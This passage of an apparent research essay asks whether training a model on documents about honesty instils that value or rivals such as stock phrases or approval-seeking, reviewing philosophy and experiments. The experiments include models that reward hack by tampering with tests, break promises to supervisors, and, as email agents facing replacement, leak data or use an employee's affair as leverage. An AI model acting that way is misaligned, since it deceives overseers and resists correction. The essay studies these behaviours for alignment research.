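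The best reply came from the comments on the post. Byrnes had foreseen the objection that language models already judge odd science-fiction cases quite sensibly, and he answered that such cases are not really new to them because the internet is full of science fiction. A truly new situation would be as foreign to the model as the modern world would be to an ancient Egyptian. One commenter replied that Claude Opus can already reason in detail about fairly unfamiliar situations, using moral intuitions from pretraining text, people's discussions of morality and Anthropic's later training on written principles. The commenter also thought that much of morality comes from culture and explicit argument, not from instinct, arguing that almost nobody objected to slavery before the eighteenth century, even people who saw its cruelty every day, and that concern for all beings everywhere is largely a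 product of reasoning in words. A system that has absorbed those arguments might therefore have something to consult in new situations after all. The commenter also doubted that humans cope with real novelty any better than models do.

Byrnes conceded part of this. He wrote that he might have been thinking about the illusion in the wrong way, and that current language models are basically fine, which he thinks is mainly because they imitate human data. He still worries that a future kind of AI will not learn by imitation, that reinforcement learning will increasingly shape language models, and that competition will reward systems that are determined and willing to bend rules.

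The commenter's reply is fairly strong for honesty, because people have written at length about whether a misleading silence is a lie, and a model trained on those arguments can reproduce and extend them. But it does so when somebody raises the question. While the model is drafting the charity's report, nobody asks whether an accurate selection of facts could deceive, and the crude variable may guide the draft.

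### Phrases that go with the word

Training on documents teaches a network to predict words, and phrases such as "to be completely transparent", "I could be wrong about this" and "I owe you a correction" reliably occur near "honest". The network can easily improve its predictions by learning to produce these phrases. The documents may make this more likely, because developers usually have a language model write them, and a model that writes thousands of articles on one theme tends to repeat the same expressions. An assistant that has learned honesty as a set of phrases could open with "To be completely transparent" and then give a made-up sales figure. An honest assistant with no figure would say that it has none, perhaps in words unlike those in the documents.

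Byrnes's worry that a system might value a person saying "human flourishing" instead of human flourishing itself is a cruder version of this problem. He had argued that a system with the right target would not deceive itself. Someone who loves the moon would not choose to believe that the moon is a paper circle taped to the ceiling, because they judge that plan by their present love of the real moon. A reader of the original proposal replied that the same reasoning protects a mistaken value just as well. Someone who already believes the paper circle is the moon will resist correction, since a real moon is much harder to protect. This matters for a language model only if it can influence its own training, in which case it could preserve an early error in binding.

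Of the four rival readings, wording is probably the easiest to rule out. A phrase helps to predict text only where it occurs, so a developer can vary the phrasing. Paraphrases like those in the Pangolin experiment are a start, but paraphrases by one model may have similar phrasing, so translations or documents by several writers would be safer. This reading is also easy to test, because an assistant limited to answering "yes" or "no" cannot use candid phrases, and its answers show whether it learned anything else.

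### A fact about somebody else

A language model trained on *Hamlet* can describe the prince's indecision without becoming indecisive. Similarly, a document that begins "The assistant made by this company is honest" could simply add one more character to the thousands the model can already describe. Knowing about that character is enough to predict the rest of the document, so the training doesn't require the model to become honest itself. In this case, the model may have learned exactly the meaning of "honest" that the developer intended, but applied it to a character instead of to itself.

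Suppose a bank licenses the model and names it Nora. A customer asks Nora whether the bank's savings account pays the best rate available, and Nora can see that a rival pays more. If the model has learned honesty as its own value, Nora will tell the customer about the rival. If it has learned only that its developer's assistant is honest, it could recommend the bank's account and still explain correctly, when asked, that the developer's assistant would have mentioned the rival. Similarly, a model that edits code overnight, with no user and no name, may not connect the task with the assistant it read about.

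One answer to this worry is that a description was enough to make the Pangolin models act, at least some of the time, as the character it described. Developers can also write about the assistant under many names and in many kinds of work, then fine-tune the model to speak as that character. This makes the model likely to treat itself as the subject of those descriptions in ordinary conversation. Developers can only learn by testing whether it also does so when it speaks as Nora or works on code overnight.

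### Rabbits and sums

The American philosopher W. V. O. Quine raised this problem with the example of a linguist who is learning an unknown language without an interpreter. When a rabbit runs past, the linguist asks "Gavagai?", the local people say yes, and he writes down "rabbit". But "gavagai" could also mean the attached parts of a rabbit, or a brief stage in a rabbit's life, and pointing at a rabbit also points at these. The linguist could ask whether this gavagai is the same as that one, but he would need the local expression for "the same", and he can bring back any of the other readings by translating that expression differently. Quine's conclusion, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation*, is that there is no fact of the matter about which translation is correct.

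Two details of Quine's example closely resemble the other things "honesty" could select. He insisted that the local people agree in response to the pattern of light reaching their eyes, so a good enough imitation rabbit would also get their agreement, much as an answer that only looks honest gets the same rating as an honest one. He also imagined a fly that lives around rabbits. People who know the fly say "Gavagai" when they glimpse it near something moving in the grass, and the linguist, who doesn't know it, can't tell how much of their agreement comes from the word's meaning and how much from their knowledge of rabbits. Typical signs of honesty could mislead a network in the same way.

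Quine's thesis is in one way more radical than the developer's problem, since he claimed that no possible evidence could decide between his translations. But it should worry her less, because the differences between those translations don't affect what a model does. Someone who protects rabbits also protects rabbit parts, and a model that thought in rabbit stages would do nothing unusual. Honesty and the appearance of honesty, however, lead to different acts, as the false confession shows. Evidence can therefore distinguish them, but the training data may not contain it.

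In his book on Ludwig Wittgenstein, Saul Kripke asked what determines how a word applies to a new case after a finite number of examples. Verheggen restates the puzzle in *Kripke's Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language at 40*. Someone who has so far added only numbers smaller than 57 is asked for 68 + 57 and answers 125. A sceptic suggests that by "+" she has always meant "quus", a function that gives the sum for numbers below 57 and gives 5 otherwise. All her earlier answers fit quus, so the sceptic asks what fact about her makes 125 the answer she ought to give. The puzzle applies to every word, so it also arises whenever a model trained on a finite amount of text about honesty meets an unfamiliar case.

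The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein* gives three objections to the view that she meant addition because she was disposed to answer 125. First, her dispositions are finite, since some numbers are too long for her to add in a lifetime. Second, she makes systematic mistakes, and if she means whatever she is disposed to answer, then a person who always forgets to carry computes some other function perfectly. Third, the meaning of "+" has to determine what she should answer, but a disposition determines only what she will answer.

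A developer who tests a model on the word "dishonest" in 10,000 cases learns how it tends to use the word. If it gets 50 wrong, she cannot tell from the score whether it has the right concept and applied it wrongly in those cases, or has a slightly different concept and applied it perfectly. To find out, she would have to check whether the 50 cases have something in common.

Kripke's Wittgenstein stops looking for a fact that settles what someone means and asks when people may say that she means addition. Roughly, they may say so when her answers agree with the community's. This may be a reasonable view of human speech, but it does little to reassure a developer, because a model would also agree with people's verdicts if its word "honest" selected whatever people praise.

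### What naturalness rules out

The reply that helps most with quus comes from the philosopher David Lewis. As Williams explains in *Lewis on Reference and Eligibility*, Lewis came to hold in the early 1980s that a good interpretation of a language should fit how people use it and also favor "natural" meanings, that is, properties that mark real similarities between things. On one measure, a property is less natural the longer its definition is in basic terms. This favors addition over quus, whose definition needs the extra clause about 57. Likewise, "tiger" means tigers, not animals that look like tigers from far off, even if speakers have only ever seen the animals from far off. The meaning that best fits usage may not be the most natural one, and the best interpretation balances the two.

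Weatherson disputes this usual account of Lewis in *The Role of Naturalness in Lewis's Theory of Meaning*, so it is safer to judge the idea on its merits than on Lewis's authority. For a network, the nearest equivalent of naturalness would be a preference for variables that are easy to represent and useful in many predictions. Such a preference would make it very unlikely that "honest" came to mean "truthful until 2030 and flattering afterwards". An unlimited number of concepts like that fit every document ever written, and the preference would rule out nearly all of them. This helps because no developer could write documents against each one.

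The tiger example, which favours the thing over its appearance, supports honesty over apparent honesty less than it seems to. A tiger is there whether or not anyone looks at it, whereas honesty already concerns what a speaker leads other people to believe. Apparent honesty therefore doesn't take much longer to define than honesty, which is essentially Byrnes's objection to the claim that "don't be misleading" is the simpler rule. Apparent honesty may even fit the data better, since many employers give good references to people with good reputations. Approval and typicality are also natural concepts. People used both long before there was an AI to train, and a network needs both to predict what people write.

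"Honesty" is also a less natural category than "tiger". Competent speakers disagree about whether a white lie or a tactful silence is dishonest, and a preference for natural meanings might supply an answer that the developer did not intend. Byrnes adds in *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* that the categories that seem natural now may not stay so. Whether a new technology is good depends on what the world is like once people use it, and the natural categories in that world may differ from ours. Carlsmith's case of a thousand copies of one model, in which one copy withholds what another knows, is a small example, because it is no longer obvious what "the speaker" refers to.

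### Longer definitions

A developer who distrusts the bare word can define it, for example by writing, "The assistant never tries to make anyone believe something that it does not itself believe." This is clearly better because it covers the charity's report, which the word "honest" might have missed. But "tries" and "believe" now need their own bindings. If "believe" came to select what well-informed people accept, the sentence would describe a policy of repeating expert opinion. The developer could define "believe" too, but only by using more words.

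Hilary Putnam turned this regress into a general argument. Any statement meant to fix what words refer to is itself made of words, so a rival interpretation can reinterpret that statement too. Lewis agreed that declarations alone can't settle meaning. But he thought words obviously have fairly definite meanings, so he concluded that something else must help fix them, and he proposed natural properties.

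A developer has an easier task than Putnam's, because she only has to rule out the few rivals that a network is likely to learn. A definition helps her do this if it leads to words whose bindings are safer, or if it implies something about a case where the rivals differ. Making a definition longer does not by itself achieve either. In the cheese example, one coat and an aunt's disapproval raised the probability of low price from 0.35 to 0.91, but a page of synonyms for "affordable" would not have changed it.

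Definitions of this sort weaken even the approval reading, although it can be adjusted to fit each one. If the text describes the assistant as honest "even when nobody would know", the rival value can become "what people would praise if they did know". If the false-confession story is added, the imagined judge must also know whether the assistant kept copies of the files. Each clause requires a better-informed judge, and a judge who knows all the facts praises nearly the same acts that honesty requires. The two values then differ only where fully informed people would still call the wrong thing honest, and in those cases the developer may have no better idea of the right answer than they do. Long definitions also carry risks, since a list of examples can become a new stereotype and a clause repeated in every document can become a new stock phrase.

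Some researchers hope to escape the regress with a concept so precise that it never needs interpreting. Byrnes thinks this is not obviously hopeless, but he knows of no concept that meets his three conditions. The concept would have to be precise in every future the AI could bring about, it would have to be safe for a powerful AI to pursue single-mindedly, and achieving it would have to help protect society against other, hostile AIs. Honesty, used as a limit on what an assistant may do, doesn't have to help protect society against other AIs, but it clearly isn't precise in every future the assistant could bring about.

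Wittgenstein responded to the puzzle by arguing that understanding a rule cannot always consist in giving another interpretation of it. At some point, understanding shows in whether someone follows or breaks the rule in an actual case. Likewise, a model's understanding of the definitions it was trained on shows only in cases that the definitions did not mention.

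## Experiments in which documents decide how the same examples are generalized

A researcher can find out what documents teach by training two copies of a model on the same examples but different documents. If the copies then behave differently in situations the examples did not cover, the difference very probably comes from the documents. Several groups have run such experiments, mostly in 2026.

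Berglund and colleagues first showed that fine-tuning on descriptions alone could change a model's behaviour, using descriptions of Pangolin and six other invented chatbots. The effect was small. After fine-tuning on paraphrased descriptions, GPT-3 did the right task 17% of the time when the prompt named the chatbot, compared with about 2% before. When the model had to combine two documents, one linking a company to its chatbot and one linking the chatbot to its task, the best score was 9%. With enough paraphrases, even the smallest models could recall the descriptions, so in many of the failures the model could repeat the description but did not act on it.

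The same group then added reinforcement learning. They trained two copies of Meta's LLaMA-7B to write film reviews, one of which had already trained on documents about Pangolin. The reward for both was a score between 0 and 1 for a positive tone, plus 10 for answering in German, and nothing in the prompt hinted at the bonus. After 500 training steps, the copy with the Pangolin documents answered in German 88% of the time and earned an average reward of 9.16. The other copy never found the bonus and levelled off at 0.94. Afterwards, the copy trained on the documents also tended to answer in German under other chatbots' names, so the documents had helped it find the behaviour but had not limited the behaviour to Pangolin.

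### One set of cheeses and two specs

In the film-review experiment, the reward clearly favoured German. The cheese experiment by Li and colleagues is a purer test because its examples favour neither of the two values. The researchers wrote two model specs, which are developers' written descriptions of how their models should behave and why. One spec explained a set of cheese preferences, such as cream cheese over Brie, by a concern for affordability. The other explained the same preferences by an attachment to American things.

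For each spec, Li and colleagues produced a large set of synthetic documents, model-written texts that discuss the spec in the style of ordinary articles or memos. They trained one copy of Llama 3.1-8B, a small base model from Meta, on each set, then fine-tuned both copies on the same chats about cheese. The copy trained on the affordability documents then preferred more affordable items in art, transport and fashion. The copy trained on the pro-American documents endorsed more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. The chats covered none of these subjects. The researchers repeated the training with four random seeds, so the results are unlikely to be due to chance.

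The Bayes calculation about cheese predicted this effect, but the experiment confirms only its direction, because the factor of 20 was invented.

The researchers also trained copies on the documents and general instructions, without the cheese chats. These copies extended the value to new subjects less well than copies that were also trained on the chats. So the chats helped, even though they were equally consistent with both values. This result fits the mechanism suggested earlier, in which documents determine which variable the chats strengthen, but it also fits the simpler explanation that documents alone have a weak effect on how a model talks.

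Affordability and patriotism are very different values, so telling them apart is an easier test than the one honesty poses. Li and colleagues tested each value in its own domains, consumer goods for affordability and political opinions for pro-American values. A model that had learned that "affordable" means "looks cheap" or "what thrifty people praise" would probably have done just as well on art, transport and fashion, because it would prefer a bus ticket to a taxi fare on all three readings. Separating these readings would have required questions like whether to choose a smart coat for £30 or a shabby one for £80. The experiment shows that documents can determine which of two very different explanations of the same examples a model adopts, but not that they can do so when the explanations are similar.

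### What 164 examples can undo

Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, ran a similar experiment on a larger scale and then tried to find conditions under which the result failed. Their models play a clerk who assigns crews to trading voyages in an invented sea. One set of documents described clerks who always choose the cheapest crew. Another described clerks who follow a charter, which assigns each voyage to whichever crew with the necessary skills has had the fewest voyages that year, regardless of price. The researchers invented the world to keep associations from pretraining out of the results, although they concede that this is hard to do completely.

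The largest model tested, GLM-4.5-Air, has about 110 billion weights, against 8 billion for the Llama model in the cheese experiment. It trained on 190 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of documents. Each copy then trained on 8,192 examples in which the cheapest crew was also the right choice under the charter. On new voyages where the cheapest crew was not the right choice under the charter, the copy with the charter documents followed the charter 90% of the time, and the copy with the profit documents took the cheapest crew 92% of the time. This repeats the cheese result in a different setting and with a larger model.

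The researchers then replaced 164 of the 8,192 examples (2%) with examples that favoured the rule that conflicted with the documents. In the copy with the charter documents, charter choices fell from 90% to 13%. In the copy with the profit documents, choices of the cheapest crew fell from 92% to 46%.

Bayes' rule suggests why 164 examples could outweigh 190 million tokens. A clerk who follows the price fits all 8,192 examples, while a clerk who follows the charter fits all but 164. Suppose, using invented factors like the earlier ones, that the documents had made the charter a million times more probable than the price rule, and that each contrary example was only ten times more probable under the price rule. Six contrary examples would then make the two explanations equally probable. However strongly the documents favor the charter at first, enough contrary examples will outweigh them.

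For honesty, the contrary examples would be the raters' mistakes, which favour the policy of saying what raters believe. Quite a small error rate could therefore outweigh documents about honesty. The comparison isn't exact, because the contrary examples about crews all pointed clearly to price, whereas real raters make scattered mistakes that a model may find harder to predict. But developers who hope documents will make up for imperfect ratings should take the result seriously.

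Ordinary conversation did not reveal the change. The copy that had switched to the cheapest crew knew the charter's clauses about as well as the copy that still followed them, and was about equally likely to claim that it preferred rules to profit. The copies differed when they had to assign crews. Where all the examples were ambiguous, the copy with the charter documents kept choosing the charter's crew as the researchers raised that crew's price. With 2% contrary examples, the rate of choosing that crew dropped sharply as the price rose. Carlsmith points out that an aversion to lying has a finite weight. Similarly, a small amount of contrary training may leave the value in place but reduce its weight, so that the model gives it up for a smaller saving.

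Baines and colleagues also tested rules that no example demonstrated, which is closer to what developers want from documents about honesty. They fine-tuned models on examples of five of the charter's seven clauses, so only the documents covered the other two. GLM-4.5-Air followed those two clauses 53% of the time, compared with 19% for a copy trained without the charter documents. For Google's Gemma 3 model with 27 billion weights, the figures were 37% and 26%. The documents made both models follow those clauses more often, but not reliably.

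Some of the documents contained worked cases in which a clerk applied a clause to particular crews. When the researchers replaced the worked cases for the two undemonstrated clauses with general descriptions of the practice, the gain shrank in both models. Some of the documents' effect may therefore come from the small demonstrations inside them. This is a problem for the case for declarative training, which is strongest where a developer can describe an act but can't supply examples of it. The problem may be smaller for honesty, since a writer can invent a worked case about a hidden fault even if they can't find such faults in real programs.

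The later training method also mattered. In another Gemma model trained on ambiguous examples of the right answers, the charter documents raised the rate of charter choices by 34%. With reinforcement learning on the same ambiguous voyages instead, the difference was only 8%, and the model learned to prefer the cheaper crew with or without the charter documents. When the copy trained on the charter documents wrote out its reasoning, it often used ideas from the charter to narrow down the options, and sometimes quoted it, but still chose the cheaper crew. The researchers couldn't tell whether the models had forgotten some of the rules or were ignoring them.

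The study is limited because most conditions had only one training run, assigning crews is a simple task, and AI companies may have better unpublished methods. A second experiment, on an invented programming language, gave the researchers some confidence that the weakness was not specific to crews. Models trained on documents about eight new rules, and on examples of four of them, also did not extend their learning to the other four. They used those four less as the fine-tuning went on.

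### Owls, acacias and a city in Korea

The cheese documents gave a reason for the preferences, but that reason may not have been necessary for the result. The study of behavioural couplings by Hahm and colleagues raises the possibility that documents need only link two things to have this effect, whether or not one explains the other.

Besides Ducky, the rubber duck that discourages friendships, the researchers invented Acaciawl, which loves owls and acacia trees, and Quanquer, an alien that studies quantum mechanics in order to conquer humanity. For each character they generated 1,000 documents, mixed them with an equal amount of ordinary web text, and trained Qwen3.5-9B and gpt-oss-20B on the mixture. After training on the documents alone, the models showed the character's second trait in 0% of answers. After they were also fine-tuned on the first trait, the second appeared in 23% to 93%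 of answers in every case.

To check whether any fine-tuning would have had this effect, the researchers fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on traits that resembled the first trait but did not appear in the documents, such as a love of cats instead of owls. The second trait then appeared in 0% to 10% of answers, compared with 49% to 93% after fine-tuning the same model on the first trait.

They also tested whether the model could connect traits through an intermediate one. They added documents that paired each character's second trait with a third, and checked that no document mentioned the first and third traits together. Fine-tuning on the first trait then led the model to show the third.

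| Character | Trait in the fine-tuning | Second trait, found only in documents | Second trait after fine-tuning on a similar trait | Third trait, linked only to the second, after fine-tuning on the first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acaciawl | Loves owls | Loves acacia trees | Cats 0%, eagles 9% | Names Gumi, a South Korean city, as its favourite: 100% |
| Quanquer | Prefers quantum mechanics | Wants to conquer humanity | AI 0%, chemistry 10% | Wants a vast energy-collecting structure built around the star Polaris: 71% |
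| Ducky | Explains science like a rubber duck | Discourages human friendships | Schoolteacher 0%, Mickey Mouse 4% | Recommends whisky as a birthday present for classmates: 64% |

Every set of documents asserted a link between traits, so these results do not show that it is enough for two traits to occur near each other in text. The instructions for writing the documents presented the love of owls and acacias as a marker of Acaciawl, and added that anyone who does not favour owls has no favourite tree. They also gave Quanquer and Ducky motives. Ducky, for example, recommends whisky because it expects the present to cause trouble between friends. The Acaciawl documents gave no reason why someone who loves owls should love acacias, but the link formed anyway.

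The model could connect a love of owls to Gumi only through acacias. The documents about Gumi did not mention owls or use the name Acaciawl, so the model had to carry the association from one set of documents to another and cannot simply have recognised the character and recalled what it knew.

This is a problem for anyone who wants a value word to attach only to the value. Documents about honest assistants mention many things besides honesty, including apologies, careful hedging and grateful users. If the documents present these as marks of an honest assistant, fine-tuning on honest answers could bring them out, as fine-tuning on owls brought out acacias. That outcome would support the wording reading, in which the word attaches to nearby phrases, about as well as it would support the reading developers intend.

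The couplings also suggest that the cheese experiment may have worked by association. The documents linked cream cheese to a liking for affordable things, and fine-tuning on cheese brought out that liking. The model would have needed a general concept of affordability, since it applied the concept to art and fashion, but it need not have treated affordability as the reason for choosing the cheese. A third set of documents, listing both tastes without connecting them, would help to show whether the explanation mattered, but the blog post by Li and colleagues describes no such set. If the list worked as well as the explanation, developers would not need to worry about how well their documents argue, but they would need to be much more careful about everything the documents mention.

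Fine-tuning in the opposite direction worked for two of the characters. For example, teaching a love of acacias produced a love of owls in 100% of answers. It failed completely for Ducky, as models that learned to discourage friendships did not start to talk like a rubber duck. Hahm and colleagues suspect that the sober tone of the training answers taught the models not to talk that way, although they didn't test this. If they are right, training examples can suppress a trait that documents have linked to them, and developers could use this to prevent some unwanted associations.

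A short instruction could also have the same effect as fine-tuning. When a prompt told the models to show the first trait, the second appeared in 45% to 56% of answers, up from 0% under ordinary questioning. Training the model against the second trait in advance kept it from appearing at all, but the researchers knew which trait to target. A developer who has published ten thousand pages about honest assistants would have to guess what else in those pages the model had linked to honesty.

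### Documents about cheating that contain no cheating

*Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking* (Hu, Wright and colleagues, Anthropic, 2025) gives some evidence against the simplest form of the wording reading, because the experiment changed the claims in the documents while keeping the vocabulary much the same. Reward hacking means earning a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the request, such as tampering with the tests for a program instead of fixing the program.

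The researchers had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write two sets of documents about Claude. In one, Claude always aims to do what the user intends and never reward hacks. In the other, Claude aims to maximise its reward and hacks whenever it can. Both sets discuss the behaviour without demonstrating it, and terms related to AI and reward hacking appear about equally often in both. The researchers further trained several pretrained models on one set or the other, then gave them tasks with some temptation to cheat. One task asked for a persuasive technical review of a phone, and the model counted as hacking if it exaggerated the phone's features or played down reported faults.

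| Model and measure | Before the documents | After documents in which Claude hacks | After documents in which Claude never hacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest model, reward hacking | 4.7% | 9.1% | 3.5% |
| Haiku, reward hacking | 4.1% | 7.2% | 2.9% |
| Largest model, reasoning about reward | 0.5% | 7.3% | 2.2% |
| Haiku, reasoning about reward | 0.1% | 4.5% | 0.3% |

The two sets of documents used the same vocabulary but moved the rate of hacking in opposite directions, so the words alone cannot explain the effect. The models had learned something about what Claude does. The effects were modest and varied between models. One mid-sized model did not hack more after training on the documents in which Claude hacks, and the researchers could not explain why. The smallest model did not hack less after training on the documents in which Claude never hacks, perhaps because it already struggled to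 give coherent answers. The set in which Claude hacks was also larger, at 150 million tokens against 92 million, but most of the change had occurred by about 59 million.

The last column of the table shows that after training on documents in which Claude never hacks, the largest model cheated less but reasoned about maximising reward more than four times as often as before. Hu and colleagues think this happened because some of the documents argued that Claude follows the user's intent because doing so is the best way to earn reward. The model learned some of the commitment to users and some of the reward-based argument for it. A rate of 2.2% is low, but this is one way in which documents that explain a value could push it towards the approval reading. A natural argument for honesty, that it earns people's trust, carries the same risk.

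Later training removed the most harmful effects. The researchers first applied very light reinforcement learning that rewarded only the format of answers. After this, the Haiku model trained on documents about hacking tried to overwrite the tests for its programs in 0.09% of cases, against 0.02% for a model without the documents. After realistic training in being a helpful assistant, such attempts fell to about zero, and the rise in deceptive behaviour also disappeared, with one small exception. Some weaker effects persisted. Documents in which Claude hacks still produced slightly more hacking, although some of the differences may be chance. Documents in which it never hacks still reduced hacking after reinforcement learning, but had no effect after demonstration training.

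Baines and colleagues found the reverse with their crews, where documents had much less influence after reinforcement learning than after demonstrations. The two results needn't conflict. Hu and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning preserved more because it works on the model's own answers, which already reflect the documents, whereas demonstrations come from outside. In the crew experiment, the demonstrations were deliberately ambiguous, so the documents could influence how the model generalized from them. Whether demonstrations or reinforcement learning better preserves a value taught by documents probably depends on what the demonstrations and rewards contain, so a developer can't assume that either is safe.

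Hu and colleagues also ran a test that varied only the documents and kept the later training the same. They trained the models on demonstrations of being helpful, after which all of them showed little reasoning about reward. Then they let the models practise on tasks that rewarded both honest solutions and hacks. Every model began to hack more, but those that had trained on documents about a reward-hacking Claude reasoned about reward far more often than the others. The documents still affected the results of later training, even though their effect had seemed to be gone. Hahm and colleagues saw the same delayed effect with their characters, but here the models had gone through some ordinary assistant training in between.

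Hu and colleagues describe their work as preliminary, and it used far more text on one subject than a model would normally be trained on. Models that learn to reward hack sometimes become misaligned in other ways, and *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) reports that training on synthetic documents did not prevent this.

### When the grader wants something else

For honesty, the most important rival explanation is that the model seeks approval, and none of these experiments was designed to separate the two. The closest to such a test is *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at OpenAI and Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation. It examines whether a model does what its developers intend or what its grader rewards. The grader is the automatic process that scores the model's answers in training. Its rewards usually match the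 developers' intentions, so behaviour alone doesn't show which one the model follows.

The researchers trained one copy of a model on documents in which the grader rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and a second copy on documents with these preferences reversed. The documents described only what each party wanted and never how an AI behaves, because a model might otherwise imitate the AI in the text. Both copies then faced a coding task that they could complete only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor.

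The models were intermediate versions of OpenAI's o3 from a capability-focused training run with no safety training, so the results don't describe any product that people have used. A late version broke the promise 87% of the time when the documents described the grader as rewarding task completion, and 9% of the time when they described it as rewarding honesty. For an earlier version from the same run, the rates were 40% and 24%. Most of the late version's good behaviour in this test therefore depended on what it had learned about the grader, and this dependence had grown during reinforcement learning.

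The researchers also tested the method on copies of another model, which they had trained separately to please the grader, the users or OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, they could use it to identify which copy was which.

A first version of the method had failed because it described the preferences of only one party at a time. A copy of the model trained to please OpenAI's leadership was given documents in which European law requires a certain style of code. It reasoned that the leadership must support European law, and adopted the style. Højmark and colleagues call this belief transfer. Something similar could happen with documents in which users praise an honest assistant. The model may infer that the developers want it to win praise, or that users are good judges of honesty, and it would behave the same way on ordinary questions in either case.

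Højmark and colleagues tested a motive that reward had already produced. There seems to be no published experiment that teaches a value through documents and then tests whether the model connects the value's name with the value itself or with approval. Existing methods would be enough to run one. Two copies of a model could first train on different sets of documents that both describe the assistant as honest. In one set users always thank it, and in the other they often leave annoyed. Both copies would then train on the same chats, in which the true answer is also the welcome one. The test would be a case like the false confession about secret copies of a user's files.

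If the copy with the grateful users confessed more often than the copy with the annoyed ones, the praise in the documents had become part of what "honest" meant to the model. If neither confessed, the result would be encouraging but harder to interpret, because pretraining might already have given both copies a sound concept of honesty. A third copy, given the chats but not the documents, would show how much of the good behaviour came from the documents. The researchers would also have to state separately what the user wants and what the developers want. Otherwise, a copy might confess because it had concluded that its developers wanted users to be satisfied.

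## Experiments that compare bare rules with explained values

The documents about cheeses, crews and invented characters described different values. A developer who has chosen a value must still decide how much to write about it. She could state only a rule, add her reasons, or split the rule into detailed sub-rules. Several groups have compared these options.

Suppose an office assistant has learned the rule "Do not reveal confidential information." It could interpret the rule as protecting the people the information concerns, or as protecting the company. The two readings almost always lead to the same behaviour. But suppose the assistant discovers that a manager plans to replace it with a worse system and is having an affair. If the rule exists to protect the company, the assistant might justify using the affair to stop him. The developer could add a reason, such as "People should be able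 to trust the assistant with a secret even when it thinks revealing the secret would do some good." That sentence is much more likely under the first reading than the second, so it serves the same purpose as the clause about coats and train tickets in the cheese document.

Adding reasons to the training text also makes it longer and may make it better. Reasons in examples of the assistant's answers may also teach the assistant to weigh its options aloud before acting, which might improve its conduct whichever value it had learned. Unless the experiment controls for these changes, a drop in bad behaviour after training on reasons is weak evidence that the reasons identified the intended value.

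A model can also behave well after training with a very short text. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes a 2023 comparison by the team behind Constitutional AI, a method in which an AI judges answers against written principles. The team compared detailed lists of principles with a single instruction, roughly to do what is good for humanity. The model trained with the single instruction behaved quite well, and it detected harm better than a model trained on human ratings. But in this method the judge reads the principle, and the trained model mostly receives scores. The result therefore shows that a model can interpret a short phrase sensibly, but not that training on the phrase gives a model the value.

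### An assistant that is about to be replaced

Li and colleagues tried explained values on a much harder test than the one about cheese. The model works as a company's email agent, learns from the messages that it may be replaced, and can prevent this by doing harm, such as leaking company data or endangering an employee. Its training examples were single chat exchanges, but in the test it has to read a long series of messages and use tools, and nobody points out the temptation. To behave well, it also has to accept being replaced.

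The spec for this experiment covered self-preservation. In it, the researchers explained how fear of termination can distort judgement and why an AI with limited knowledge should distrust arguments that the end justifies the means, and they drew on Buddhist ideas about impermanence. They trained two Alibaba models, Qwen2.5 and Qwen3, each with 32 billion weights, on documents about the spec and then on example chats. The rate of harmful acts fell from 68% to 5% in Qwen2.5 and from 54% to 7% in Qwen3. Training without the documents, on chats in which the assistant also wrote out its reasoning, reduced the rate only to 48% in Qwen2.5 and 14% in Qwen3.

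A habit of deliberating learned from the examples cannot explain this advantage, because models trained on the documents and then on chats without written reasoning still did better than models trained only on chats with reasoning. More examples could make up some of the difference, though. When Li and colleagues raised the number of examples from 1,250 to 80,000, Qwen3 trained on written reasoning alone eventually caught up, but by then both methods were near zero on the test, which had become too easy to distinguish them. The documents mainly reduced the number of examples needed. With them, Qwen2.5 needed about 40 times fewer examples for similar results, although the researchers ran this part of the study with only one random seed.

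This design isolates the effect of the documents but not of the reasons in them, because the documents also added 41 million tokens of text on almost exactly the subject of the test. An experiment by OpenAI suggests that the subject alone might help. On its conversational tests, models trained on documents about either well-behaved or misaligned AI scored at least as well as a model trained on neither. OpenAI suggests that documents on the topic made alignment more prominent to the model, whatever the AIs in them did. These documents also gave the AIs' reasons for their choices, yet they did not improve behaviour in agent tests. But OpenAI deliberately left out safety training, so the documents had no examples of good conduct to combine with, and that combination was what worked in the Qwen experiment.

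### Five rules in three versions

Li and colleagues wrote three specs around the same five rules to test whether giving reasons for the rules mattered. The first stated each rule and what it required, with no explanation. The second added the values and motives behind each rule. The third instead added many sub-rules, until it was as long as the second. The training data for all three contained the same number of tokens, so the amount of text cannot explain any difference in results.

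Models trained on the bare rules sometimes reinterpreted the safety rules to justify a harmful act, as the office assistant did with the rule about confidential information. Li and colleagues call this policy misuse and measured it in the models' written reasoning.

| Version of the five rules | Policy misuse, Qwen2.5 | Policy misuse, Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|
| Rules only | 20% | 6% |
| Rules with more sub-rules | 12% | 2% |
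| Rules with reasons | 2% | 0% |

This is the clearest evidence that reasons help a model interpret a rule, since an equal amount of extra detail helped less. The margin is large for Qwen2.5 and small for Qwen3, which misused the rules less to begin with. All three versions included examples with written reasoning, so every model practised reasoning in writing, but the content of that reasoning may have differed. Each spec seems to have had its own examples. If so, a model trained on the spec with reasons could have practised giving those reasons in its answers as well as reading them in documents.

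Policy misuse also measures how a model argues, so a model that has learned which arguments sound acceptable would score well on it. Both longer specs did better than the bare rules on harmful acts. In their blog post, Li and colleagues report an advantage of reasons over sub-rules only for policy misuse.

It makes sense that sub-rules helped. A sub-rule such as "Do not use private information to influence decisions about your own replacement" describes a case where two readings of the main rule differ, as the story about the £30 coat did. The sub-rule settles that case more firmly than a reason would. A reason may extend to cases the writer never considered, but the model has to work out how it applies and may do so badly.

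Longer lists of rules also start to conflict. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) generated more than 300,000 questions that force a choice between principles in model specs. They found thousands of cases in which the spec contradicted itself or was ambiguous, and models from different developers showed different priorities. A developer could handle these conflicts by adding sub-rules about which rule wins, or by explaining what each rule is for. The interpretability team at Google DeepMind trained Gemini 3 Flash on documents about desirable traits. It had the most success with a description that also explained how to trade the traits off and when not to follow them, though it did not test that feature separately. Its earlier attempts used only a short list of traits and produced documents that forced the traits into unsuitable situations.

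### Refusals with and without ethical reasons

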